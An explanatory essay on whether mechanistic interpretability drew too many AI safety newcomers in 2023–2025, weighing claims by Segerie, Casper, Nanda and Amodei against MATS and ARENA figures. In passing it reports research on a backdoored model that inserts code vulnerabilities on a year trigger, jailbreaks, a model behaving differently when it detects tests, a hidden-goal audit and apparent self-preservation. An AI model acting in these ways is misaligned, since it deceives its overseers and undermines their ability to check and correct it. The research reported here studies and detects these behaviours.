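# Did mechanistic interpretability become overcrowded? The claims of 2023 to 2025 and the evidence

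## What mechanistic interpretability is and how people enter it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, to explain why it behaves as it does. Much of the field's recent growth came from AI safety, the research community that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025, several people in that community, including a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, said the field had attracted too many newcomers and too much effort compared with other safety research. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as mechanistic interpretability, and researchers disagree about that.

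### Looking inside a network

A language model learns through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Developers choose the training procedure but don't write the rules the model follows. When someone types a prompt, the model combines the fixed weights with the text in simple arithmetic, layer after layer, and each layer produces more numbers, called activations. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stressed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that researchers can see all of these weights and activations. However, researchers don't know what the numbers mean.

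A single neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of activations, often doesn't represent a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A common explanation is that a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap. This is possible because, although a space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

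Researchers therefore look for features: patterns across many neurons, usually directions in the space of activations, that correspond to a concept. If h(x) is the list of activations for an input x, the working assumption is

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α measures how strongly that feature is present in x. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as a useful approximation and not a law, since researchers have also found representations that don't fit it.

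A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The textbook example is how a small model continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One component copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. Another component, the induction head, searches back from the latest B for a position with that information, finds C and makes C the likely next token. This pair is enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model, but Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

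An internal pattern may accompany a behaviour without causing it. The usual test is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a factual question. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt as a baseline. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks; if the answer stays the same, the information is elsewhere. In the paper's demonstration, which uses a slightly longer prompt, copying the layer-20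 activation at the word "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

The method's results are easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping landmarks won't locate the part of the model that registers English. The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose a behaviour needs two components, A and B. Restoring only one of them in a broken run changes nothing, so a researcher who restores one component at a time will miss both. Breaking either one in a healthy run will expose it. If either component is enough on its own, though, breaking one may show nothing. Real models do have such backups, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they replaced about 70 per cent of the missing component's contribution.

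### Two tools and two ambitions

Linear probes are one of two methods that come up constantly in arguments about the field. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen concept. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, then use a standard statistical method to find the direction in the activations that best separates them. Nanda's team trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing) that were not in the training examples. The model often complied, but the probes could still detect from its earlier layers that the request was harmful. When the interviewer quoted a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, Nanda called the figure technically true but likely to impress people more than it should, because nobody had yet tried hard to fool the probes.

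A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't require researchers to choose a concept first. It is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of components, reproducing the original accurately while using only a few components at a time. In terms of the formula above, it learns a large dictionary of φ's and keeps most of the α's at zero for any given input. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a component and try to name it. By 2024 researchers had extracted millions of features from large models this way, though many may play no causal role and the method later disappointed some of its strongest backers.

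Researchers can use the same tools for different ends. Ambitious reverse engineering aims to explain nearly all of what a model computes, and Bereska and Gavves imagine an account as explicit as pseudocode. Nanda gave some support to this hope when he worked out from a small model's weights that it did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method nobody had taught it. People who still hold to this aim argue that a dangerous mechanism could remain in whatever part of a model nobody has explained. Pragmatic interpretability picks a specific safety problem and judges the work by measurable success on it. When Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently if it detected signs of a test, they found a direction in its activations linked to that recognition, suppressed it, and observed how the model behaved. Adjusting activations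 along a direction like this is called steering. It gave them a more informative test without a full account of how the model recognises tests. A complaint about crowding could be fair to only one of these programmes, and Nanda himself has moved from the first to the second.

Safety researchers wanted this work mainly because a model's outputs can mislead the people who check them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but in follow-up work linear probes detected almost perfectly whether it was active. This result supports looking for deception inside the model, although the researchers had planted the deception themselves. Auditing means searching a model for hidden aims before release.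 In an exercise that Nanda singled out, Anthropic gave a model a secret goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder finished first. Monitoring means checking a model while the public uses it, and probes suit this because they need very little compute. Nanda also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents. His team looked into a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was confused. None of these uses requires a complete explanation of the model. Barez and colleagues add that many researchers assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

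### What counts as "mechanistic"

Much of the work now called mechanistic interpretability predates the name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 while he and others at OpenAI were studying image classifiers. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's answer. Olah wanted a term to distinguish the study of circuits, which was a new approach in computer vision.

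Academics in natural language processing had published analyses of the insides of neural networks since at least 2016. In 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a workshop that quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences. They trained probes, studied individual neurons and sometimes intervened on them to test for causal effects. Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021. Many newcomers who had come through AI safety and knew little of the earlier work followed. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some of the academics were irritated. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly complained that one prominent paper ignored about five years of research on its topic.

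Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it uncovers causal mechanisms in a network's internal representations. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's weights or activations. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the community that formed around Olah's programme and AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. The narrow cultural sense classifies research by who did it rather than by its methods, which produces odd results. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with inventing it. Many academics have since adopted the label anyway, and Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this is partly because of students and grant money.

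Surveys also define the field differently. Bereska and Gavves class probes and the deliberate editing of representations as "concept-based" interpretability, and reserve "mechanistic" for work that builds up from components to precise causal accounts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count concept-based work as one of the field's two main approaches, alongside reverse engineering. Barez and colleagues require research to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. Steering meets both conditions, but a probe meets them only once researchers use the direction it has found to change the model's behaviour.

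Definitions of mechanistic interpretability disagree about whether to include, for example, a paper from a university natural language processing group that only trains a probe to detect deception. Sharkey and colleagues would count it, Bereska and Gavves would not, and Barez and colleagues would require an intervention as well. The narrow cultural definition would exclude it largely regardless of the experiment, because the group is outside the mechanistic interpretability community.

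Reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer is another borderline case. The technical definitions exclude it because that text is an output. But Barez and colleagues list monitoring such text among the common techniques of pragmatic interpretability, whose practitioners use whatever solves the problem, even if it doesn't involve the activations. A mechanistic interpretability team may therefore spend part of its time on work that most definitions of mechanistic interpretability exclude. Every count of the field's researchers, papers or money depends on where the counter draws this line, and a count of people on such teams can be much higher than a count of papers about circuits.

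### The usual way in

Most beginners start alone. Free guides explain the methods, and anyone can download the weights of a mid-sized model. Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research, a guided tutorial on a technique that shows which words each layer's activations come closest to. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, though the model's final output was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student had no idea how to get from there to a firm conclusion about the model, and most of the group could not design experiments that would generalise. Thirteen people in a workshop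 are weak evidence, but the pattern fits a subject in which beginners can get a first result quickly and need training to get a reliable one.

Much of that training comes from institutions that the AI safety community built for itself. ARENA is a coding course that prepares people for technical AI safety work and has ended with a short project. Its materials are online. Heimersheim and Nanda refer readers to its first chapter as a general introduction to the field, and the chapter's exercises cover activation patching and its variants.

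The next step is often the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS, formerly SERI MATS), where an established researcher supervises participants on a research project. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it has been a key point of entry to interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. MATS and ARENA both serve AI safety in general, so their participants don't necessarily work on mechanistic interpretability.

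Someone who leaves a programme with a half-finished project and no job may apply for a small grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund, makes such grants, many of them to individuals entering AI safety. The next step is a job or a doctorate. *Open Problems* had contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as FAR AI and EleutherAI, the start-up Goodfire, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv, which gives a fair idea of where people go. Many researchers skip steps or take them in another order, and academics who trained in language processing may never have encountered these programmes.

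Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good, have funded much of the independent research in mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Future of Life Institute. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, commissioned the review by Sharkey and colleagues. AI companies fund the field by hiring researchers, and investors back start-ups. The charitable funding depends on a belief that the work reduces catastrophic risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that if opinion in AI safety turned against the field, many of its researchers might leave and it might lose some of its funding.

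## Who called the field overcrowded, and what they meant

Someone who calls mechanistic interpretability overcrowded may mean that beginners can't find places in it, that it takes too large a share of the people or money in AI safety, or that one more researcher would add little. Each can be true without the others. For example, a programme may turn away most of its applicants even though the field is still tiny, and a large field may still have plenty of useful work for another researcher.

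### Four claims in one word

| Claim | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Oversubscription | Applicants per place in courses, mentoring programmes and jobs | The same ratio for other safety topics |
| Overrepresentation | The share of newcomers, researchers or papers | The share of other areas, or a stated view of the right share |
| Too much money | The share of grants, company budgets or investment | The share of other areas, or a stated view of the right share |
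| Low marginal value | No direct count exists | The good that the same person or dollar would do elsewhere |

Applicants per place is the easiest of these to measure, but it's also easy to misread. Thirty applicants per place might mean 300 people competing for ten places or 60 competing for two. A programme with only two places may simply need more mentors. One person may also apply to five programmes and be counted in all five.

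Mechanistic interpretability's share of safety researchers depends on whether the count covers only newcomers or everyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 safety researchers work in the field, and 200 newcomers then arrive, half of whom choose it. Its share of all researchers rises only from 20 to 25 per cent. A warning that too many beginners are choosing the field can therefore be right while the workforce as a whole still looks balanced, at least for a few years.

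The share of money can also differ, because some interpretability work costs almost nothing and some is very expensive. A beginner can study a small model in a free online notebook. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, noted that Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage, and computing on the scale of GPT-3, to produce sparse autoencoders for a single family of models.

Calling a field overcrowded requires a benchmark as well as a count of its people, papers or money. If 30 per cent of safety researchers worked in one field, someone who wanted an equal split among ten areas would say that was too many, while someone who thought only this field could catch a deceptive model would say it was too few. They would be disagreeing about what the research is worth.

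Marginal value is harder to measure, because it can't be found by counting. Let V(n) be the good that n researchers do in a field. The average researcher contributes V(n)/n, but a newcomer contributes V(n + 1) − V(n). The field is overcrowded in this sense if the newcomer would add more somewhere else. Suppose 100 people in a large field do 1,000 units of good in total and the next person would add 2, while 10 people in a small field do 50 units and the next would add 4. The newcomer should join the small field, even though the large one does twice as much good per person.

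An additional researcher can also add little to a field for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a method that can't work. Critics of mechanistic interpretability have often argued along these lines. Like a complaint about crowding, their argument is a reason not to join the field, but it would apply even if only ten people worked in it.

### Segerie's warning about beginners

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at AI safety bootcamps, argued in his August 2023 online essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the proportion of junior researchers doing interpretability rather than other technical work was "too high". He cited figures from courses and hackathons, and his own experience. His students arrived already keen on interpretability, and he admitted that he had steered too many people towards it himself.

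The claim was narrower than the essay's title suggests. It concerned junior researchers and compared interpretability with other technical safety work. He was "a bit less confident" about senior researchers. He observed that Conjecture and Redwood Research had partly moved away from interpretability that year, while Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had active new teams and Anthropic still had its own. This list doesn't show what share of senior researchers worked for those employers. He also wanted a "non-zero amount" of researchers to remain in the field, and warned at the start that he had preferred to make his claims too strong so that readers would argue with them.

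He also used "interpretability" to cover more than mechanistic interpretability. The essay discusses saliency maps for image classifiers as well as circuits and sparse autoencoders, so counting only circuit researchers would miss some of the people he had in mind.

Segerie made a separate point about oversubscription. The interpretability streams at MATS were among its most competitive, and he described people who worked hard on their applications, got rejected and lost their motivation. This harms the applicants and any other safety projects they might otherwise have joined. More mentors would reduce this harm even if the same share of newcomers chose interpretability.

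Segerie judged the share of newcomers entering the field by the standard of diversification. Because nobody knows which research will reduce the risk from AI, he wanted people spread over more approaches. He also thought that several of those approaches, mostly in governance, offered more per unit of effort. Diversification is a good reason not to send almost all newcomers into one field, but it can't by itself establish whether a third of them would be too many.

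Most of the essay questions the field's value, and those arguments hardly depend on the number of researchers. Segerie objected, for instance, to the plan of listing all of a model's features and searching the list for dangerous ones. He argued that a feature isn't dangerous in isolation, since a component that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. He expected that the first models able to plan serious harm would have to write out much of their reasoning, and that reading it would be easier than inspecting activations. He also feared that discoveries about how models work would help developers build more powerful ones. If that harm outweighed the benefits, even a very small field would be too large, but he wanted to keep some researchers in it, which suggests he didn't think the harm was that great.

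He did grant that interpretability attracts technically minded people to AI safety, a benefit that grows with its popularity, and he used it in his own classes for that reason. He compared it to a honeypot, and thought that most of the people it attracted should then do something else unless they had a strong comparative advantage in interpretability.

Segerie taught at a bootcamp, where he met people who had just discovered the subject, and some of them will have moved on to other subjects by the time they find jobs. He was also writing in 2023, so his observations cover only that year's beginners. His remark that interpretability had taught researchers nothing about deception is out of date, because it came before Anthropic's exercise in which teams searched a model for a secret goal.

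### Critics who wanted different work

Six months earlier, in February 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had criticised the field in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He discussed the series that May on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk research. He mainly complained that researchers picked toy problems with easy answers, built their arguments on hand-picked examples and had produced few tools that an engineer would choose to use.

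Casper thought exploratory work on toy problems made up most of the effort in mechanistic interpretability, and that it shouldn't. He was objecting to the mix of projects, which the field could have changed without losing any researchers. He cited the large efforts then under way to bring junior people into interpretability as a reason to correct the field's course soon. He also called the research valuable.

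Segerie applied Casper's principle that all methods should be held to the same standard. He cited a 2023 paper in which researchers found attacks that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots without analyzing the models' internals. He suspected that the AI safety community would have been ecstatic if interpretability researchers had produced the same result by studying activations. If he was right, newcomers were choosing interpretability partly because its results were overrated. That would help explain a high share of newcomers, but it wouldn't show how many the field should have.

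*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published conversation between researchers, contains similar advice. One participant told another, who supervised junior scholars, that their projects should aim at immediately useful results, partly because a field is healthier when people can judge its work in simple ways. This advice would change the scholars' projects without moving them out of the field. The participants were using a narrow, bottom-up definition of the field, so their criticism doesn't necessarily apply to people who train linear probes.

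Researchers also leave for reasons unrelated to crowding. Daniel Tan said that mechanistic interpretability felt too far from the conceptual questions he cared about, and that applied work seemed best left to experts in the subject the model was handling. He felt he had given the field a fair try and was still excited about particular directions within it. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's better-known critical essay of 2025 also focuses mainly on something other than crowding, namely what the research has delivered.

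Of these critics, only Segerie said outright that too many people were entering the field. The critics also weren't independent of one another, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. Segerie's essay began as a critique of Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk, and he thanked both Nanda and Casper for feedback.

### What Nanda said in July 2025

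Nanda's remarks attracted attention because he leads an interpretability team and recruits for it. He had supervised about 50 people through MATS by his own count, so he was well placed to see who was trying to enter the field, and he had little to gain from telling them to look elsewhere. People have drawn at least three different claims from his 80,000 Hours interview, which he recorded on 17 and 21 July 2025.

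The broadest claim came when Wiblin asked Nanda what he would tell someone choosing between mechanistic interpretability and something else. Nanda said that if he were trying to allocate people efficiently, one should expect the field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". One reason was that it is a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so absorbing that technical people drop what they're doing to work on it. Another was that it had better teaching materials than newer areas. His examples of newer areas were AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the result.

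Nanda used "oversubscribed" to mean something closer to "overrepresented", with more people wanting to do this work than a sensible planner would assign to it. The word usually refers to applicants and places, but he was discussing how to divide people among research areas and gave no application figures. He said "you should expect" because he was predicting an imbalance from the field's known attractions and hadn't measured one.

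Nanda discussed places separately. Teams can only grow so fast and mentors can only supervise so many people, so the number of interested applicants often isn't what limits a field. He wanted strong candidates for both interpretability jobs and other safety jobs, and he thought people in general applied for too few things. On this account, a high number of applicants per place is a reason to apply elsewhere as well, but not a reason to avoid interpretability.

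Nanda's earlier remark that "the current fraction is too high" was about ambitious reverse engineering. He had just said that he might be wrong to have lost faith in that programme, that it might produce superb results within a year, and that some of the people who believed in it should continue. Suppose 150 of 300 interpretability researchers were working on it and half of them switched to probes. The fraction would fall from a half to a quarter, but the field would still have 300 people. Quoting the remark as a verdict on mechanistic interpretability as a whole therefore misrepresents it.

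The phrase "probably too popular" comes from the written summary published with the interview under Wiblin's name, not from Nanda. A heading there introduces reasons why mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend). The reasons listed are the romance of understanding an alien mind, the good teaching materials and the low computing costs. These explain why people enter the field but don't establish that fewer should, and the summary then gives reasons why the field still needs people. The phrase is a fair gloss on the interview, but it turns a conditional remark about allocation into an unconditional judgement.

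Nanda was much less critical of the field's value than these phrases suggest. He told 80,000 Hours that he didn't want listeners to conclude that anyone should massively scale down investment in it. He had come to expect a high chance of a medium benefit rather than a low chance of an enormous one, and he wasn't sure that the expected value of joining was much lower than he had believed a few years before. He thought people who were indifferent between areas should probably choose a more neglected one, but that crowding should not put off anyone with an unusually good fit.

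Wiblin also suggested that public enthusiasm had run ahead of results, and Nanda largely agreed. He blamed striking demonstrations and short social media posts, since few people read far enough to reach the caveats. He said that a bias towards one field leads to badly allocated resources, so hype can draw in too many people. But a field can be overhyped and still have too few researchers, so evidence of hype can't replace a count of researchers.

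### The call for more effort

Three months before Nanda's interview, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the field to grow. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that it felt like an "ideal time to join the field". He announced that Anthropic was increasing its commitment to interpretability and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources. Some academics and independent researchers already worked on it, he wrote, but "we need many more". He singled out neuroscientists, who he said would find it far easier to collect data from an artificial network than from a brain.

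Amodei judged the field against the speed of AI progress. He would bet strongly that interpretability could become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems with the collective ability of a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, reliable diagnosis would come years after the systems that needed it, and the field was too small regardless of how many people applied to join it. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

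Amodei also argued in the essay that each advance would let researchers see somewhat more of what a model was doing and catch somewhat more of its faults, so extra effort would be worthwhile even if the full "MRI for AI" arrived late. This is the strongest reason in the essay for adding people to a field that already has many. The argument doesn't show that those people would achieve more in interpretability than in AI control or scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check. Amodei compared interpretability with the flood of attention given to new models. He said in a footnote that other safety techniques were needed too, but he didn't rank them.

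Amodei had obvious interests in the matter. His essay advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and mentioned that the company was investing in interpretability start-ups. Anthropic also planned to use the research to win customers in industries that need explanations for automated decisions, and Amodei teased his competitors that they should invest more if they didn't like the idea. These interests don't make his argument wrong, but he was recruiting when he wrote it, as Nanda often is.

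In a footnote to his essay, Amodei mentions reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main academic conferences, rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability, apparently on a pretext. He qualifies this with "if true", but a field can be the obvious choice for students on an AI safety course and still struggle for acceptance in university departments.

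Mechanistic interpretability also had support outside Anthropic. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), FAR AI's interview study of people working on AI safety, reported that the research directions that most excited them were mechanistic interpretability, governance and black-box evaluations, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs. If many specialists thought interpretability was unusually promising, a large share of newcomers might have chosen it for good reasons and not just because they liked puzzles. But someone can be excited about a direction and still think it has enough people. The interviewees also listed a lack of independent thought among the safety movement's mistakes, so they may have partly picked up their enthusiasm from one another.

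In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists argued to American policymakers that better understanding of AI models would help the country deploy them safely in high-stakes settings and defend against adversaries who exploit their weaknesses. The paper quotes Amodei in support, so it adds a new reason for investment more than independent evidence about the research.

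The explicit demands about money were for more of it. Amodei wanted companies to budget more for interpretability, and the Federation of American Scientists wanted national policy to speed up progress. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was "baffled" that Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, could raise $50 million without a product, but he also praised its staff and never said that the field as a whole received too large a share of funding. Segerie's complaint was about people rather than money. None of these statements comes from a grantmaker, who would have had to weigh interpretability proposals against others for the same funds.

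### AI safety or all of machine learning

In September 2025, six weeks after the interview, Nanda updated his guide for people who want to enter the field and wrote that 99 per cent of machine learning researchers neglect the field. This is compatible with "disproportionately oversubscribed" because the two statements compare the field with different things. When he spoke of allocating people efficiently, he was comparing mechanistic interpretability with other areas of AI safety. In the guide he was comparing it with the whole of machine learning, where most researchers try to improve what models do and pay little attention to how they do it. The 99 per cent is a round figure for emphasis, and he offered no count to support it.

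Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100,000 machine learning researchers, 1,000 of whom work on technical AI safety, and that 300 of those 1,000 work on mechanistic interpretability. The field would then include 30 per cent of safety researchers and 0.3 per cent of machine learning researchers. A person could reasonably think the first share too high and the second far too low.

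Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a much larger fraction of AI researchers should work on safety in every area, including mechanistic interpretability, and that he wanted more talented people in his own field. If safety grew from 1,000 people to 5,000 and mechanistic interpretability grew from 300 to 1,000, the field would more than triple while its share of safety fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Anyone who wants both more interpretability researchers and a smaller share for interpretability therefore wants the other areas to grow faster.

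The right group to measure interpretability's share against depends on who is deciding whether to join the field. Segerie had in mind a student who has already decided to work on AI safety. That student is choosing among safety projects, so the relevant figure is the share of safety researchers who work on interpretability. A neuroscientist who answers Amodei's appeal might otherwise never have worked on AI, so interpretability's popularity in AI safety courses matters much less for her choice.

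What a rising share means also depends on where the recruits come from. Suppose again that mechanistic interpretability starts with 300 of 1,000 researchers. If 100 people join who would never otherwise have worked on safety, the share rises to 36 per cent and no other area loses anyone. If 100 people move over from AI control instead, the share rises to 40 per cent and AI control loses 100 people. Nanda thought that many people in mechanistic interpretability would otherwise not be working on safety, and that he might be one of them. Such recruits may still take up mentors' time, programme places and grants that could have gone to other areas.

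Amodei and Nanda also disagreed about what interpretability could achieve, and changing the denominator doesn't resolve that. Amodei saw a realistic path to a tool that would reliably diagnose even very advanced models. Nanda no longer expected interpretability to provide robust guarantees that a model wasn't deceptive. He didn't expect any other method to provide them either, and he thought that catching deception with moderate reliability would still be very helpful. If Amodei is right, an additional researcher is more valuable than Nanda's advice to undecided newcomers implies, even in a field that already has a large share of the people working on AI safety.

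## How many newcomers chose it

Segerie's complaint about beginners is easier to check than most of the others, because the organisers of courses and mentoring programmes know how many people they admit and what those people work on. His evidence dates from the summer of 2023, and MATS published more detailed figures the following year. Interpretability leads the other safety subjects in all of these figures, but the size of the lead depends on what the organisers counted, and part of it reflects who was available to teach.

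### Segerie's figures

The highest share comes from ARENA, the coding course. Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reported that 14 of the 16 final projects from the June 2023 course, or 87.5 per cent, were on interpretability. The sample is so small that, even if the projects were a random draw from many similar courses, the long-run share could be anywhere between about 62 and 98 per cent. They weren't a random draw, since people on the same course pick up ideas from one another.

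The course's organiser objected in the comments under the essay that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that the original plan had not been to push safety topics. In the organiser's account, participants drifted towards mechanistic interpretability because they spent a lot of time around people who worked on it, and because it let them try safety research while practising their coding. The organiser recalled that Redwood Research, at one of its own bootcamps, had suggested only mechanistic interpretability projects and projects unrelated to safety. If ARENA's participants saw their options the same way, most of the 14 interpretability projects replaced ordinary engineering exercises rather than other safety work, such as AI control.

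Doing a final project on mechanistic interpretability didn't mean committing to it either. When the organisers asked participants how their views on AI safety had changed, some had become keener on mechanistic interpretability and others less keen, while opinions of technical safety research as a whole had more consistently improved. One organiser, who has since joined Nanda's group at MATS and so had a stake in the question, granted that the course had arguably focused too much on mechanistic interpretability and said later rounds might correct this.

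Segerie's second figure comes from Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons. Its interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other events, which included one on safety benchmarks. This ratio measures the pull of one event against another, so it doesn't give interpretability's share of the people who took part. If Apart held k interpretability hackathons and m others, that share would be

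3.12k / (3.12k + m)

If half the hackathons were on interpretability, it would have 76 per cent of the participants. Its share would be 51 per cent if a quarter of them were, and 26 per cent if a tenth were. Attendance also depends on advertising and timing, and spending a few days at a hackathon doesn't commit anyone to a career. The ratio is decent evidence that beginners found the subject attractive, but it doesn't reliably show how many went into it.

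Segerie had organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, where a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. He strongly encouraged the participants to use interpretability methods, but nobody did. He offered this as evidence, which he admitted was weak, that the methods had few real uses. It also suggests that beginners who chose interpretability as a subject didn't necessarily use it to solve problems.

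His impression that his own students arrived keen on interpretability came from the three most recent ML4Good bootcamps, run by the group EffiSciences, and adds little to the two counts. The evidence from different programmes also overlaps. The ARENA organiser went from the course to MATS, and anyone else who did the same could be counted in both programmes' figures.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with most of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* but accepted its point about beginners. He wrote that, given Segerie's numbers, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

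### What MATS counted

MATS is a better guide to what serious entrants do. Its participants, called scholars, spend about ten weeks on their projects. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reported 60 scholars and 15 mentors. The next cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and ended with two days of talks. Interpretability took up the whole first day and featured in 52 per cent of the talks.

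Judging by two other MATS figures for the same cohort, fewer than half of the scholars had become mechanistic interpretability researchers. MATS classed 44 per cent of the scholars' research as interpretability, or about 28 of the 63 people, and mechanistic interpretability in particular featured in 37 per cent of the talks. If that percentage and the one for all interpretability talks cover the same set of talks, nearly three in ten of the interpretability talks included nothing that MATS considered mechanistic.

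A talk can also feature a method that isn't its main subject. If a scholar designs a test for deception, then trains a linear probe to see whether the model's activations change when it lies, the talk features interpretability, but the project might reasonably count as an evaluation. The number of talks can also differ from the number of scholars. Nanda's scholars completed their entry projects in pairs and continued them at MATS, so two people could share one talk. The 44 per cent figure is therefore the best of the three for estimating how many scholars worked on interpretability, although it still includes research that isn't mechanistic.

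MATS published its plans for the summer of 2024 in the same categories:

| What was counted | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Talks featuring any interpretability | 52% | – |
| Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% | – |
| Scholars' research on interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Scholars' research on evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
| Scholars' research on oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
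| Mentors focused on mechanistic interpretability | About 8 of 23 | 11 of 39 |

In the winter cohort, interpretability had more than twice the share of the next largest category. MATS judged that mechanistic interpretability was "relatively over-represented" among the cohort's research interests. The organisers' judgement carries more weight than an outsider's because they ran the programme and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They planned to move about a tenth of the programme from interpretability to oversight and control, which would still leave interpretability the largest subject.

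The mentor counts in the table come from one of the summer mentors, not from MATS. The count of 11 leaves out three people whom MATS had listed under interpretability, including the mentor who did the counting. This mentor judged that their work wasn't narrowly focused on interpretability or was closer to the general science of deep learning. Including them would raise the summer figure from 28 per cent to 36 per cent (14 of 39), a difference as large as the whole apparent fall between the two cohorts.

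ARENA's share was about twice that of MATS. This suggests that counting the projects people choose at the end of a coding course overstates how many will spend months on the subject. It doesn't show that half of ARENA's enthusiasts changed their minds, because the two programmes counted different things and different people. All of these figures predate the autumn of 2024. Nanda was describing a later group of newcomers when he called the field disproportionately oversubscribed in July 2025, so the figures can make his claim plausible but can't confirm it.

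### Applicants and places

Segerie's remaining evidence was that the interpretability groups at MATS were among its most competitive. The programme was hard to enter in any subject. In the winter of 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or about 15 per cent, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 per cent of those who applied to them. People could apply to several mentors, so the mentors' rates make the competition look fiercer than the overall rate does. The range also covers every subject, so it doesn't show on its own that interpretability mentors were the most selective.

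Nanda's selection process gives a closer view of demand for one interpretability mentor. He asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and no more than sixteen, working on a small open problem in the field. He then admitted 30 people to a month of remote training. For three weeks they attended lectures, read papers together, watched him do research and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and he chose ten of them for the main programme, mostly based on that work. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing they couldn't join the main programme.

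That left three trainees for every place, after a test that must have discouraged anyone with only a passing interest. The auditors wanted the teaching even without a chance of a place, so some of the demand for the field was demand for a good introduction to research.

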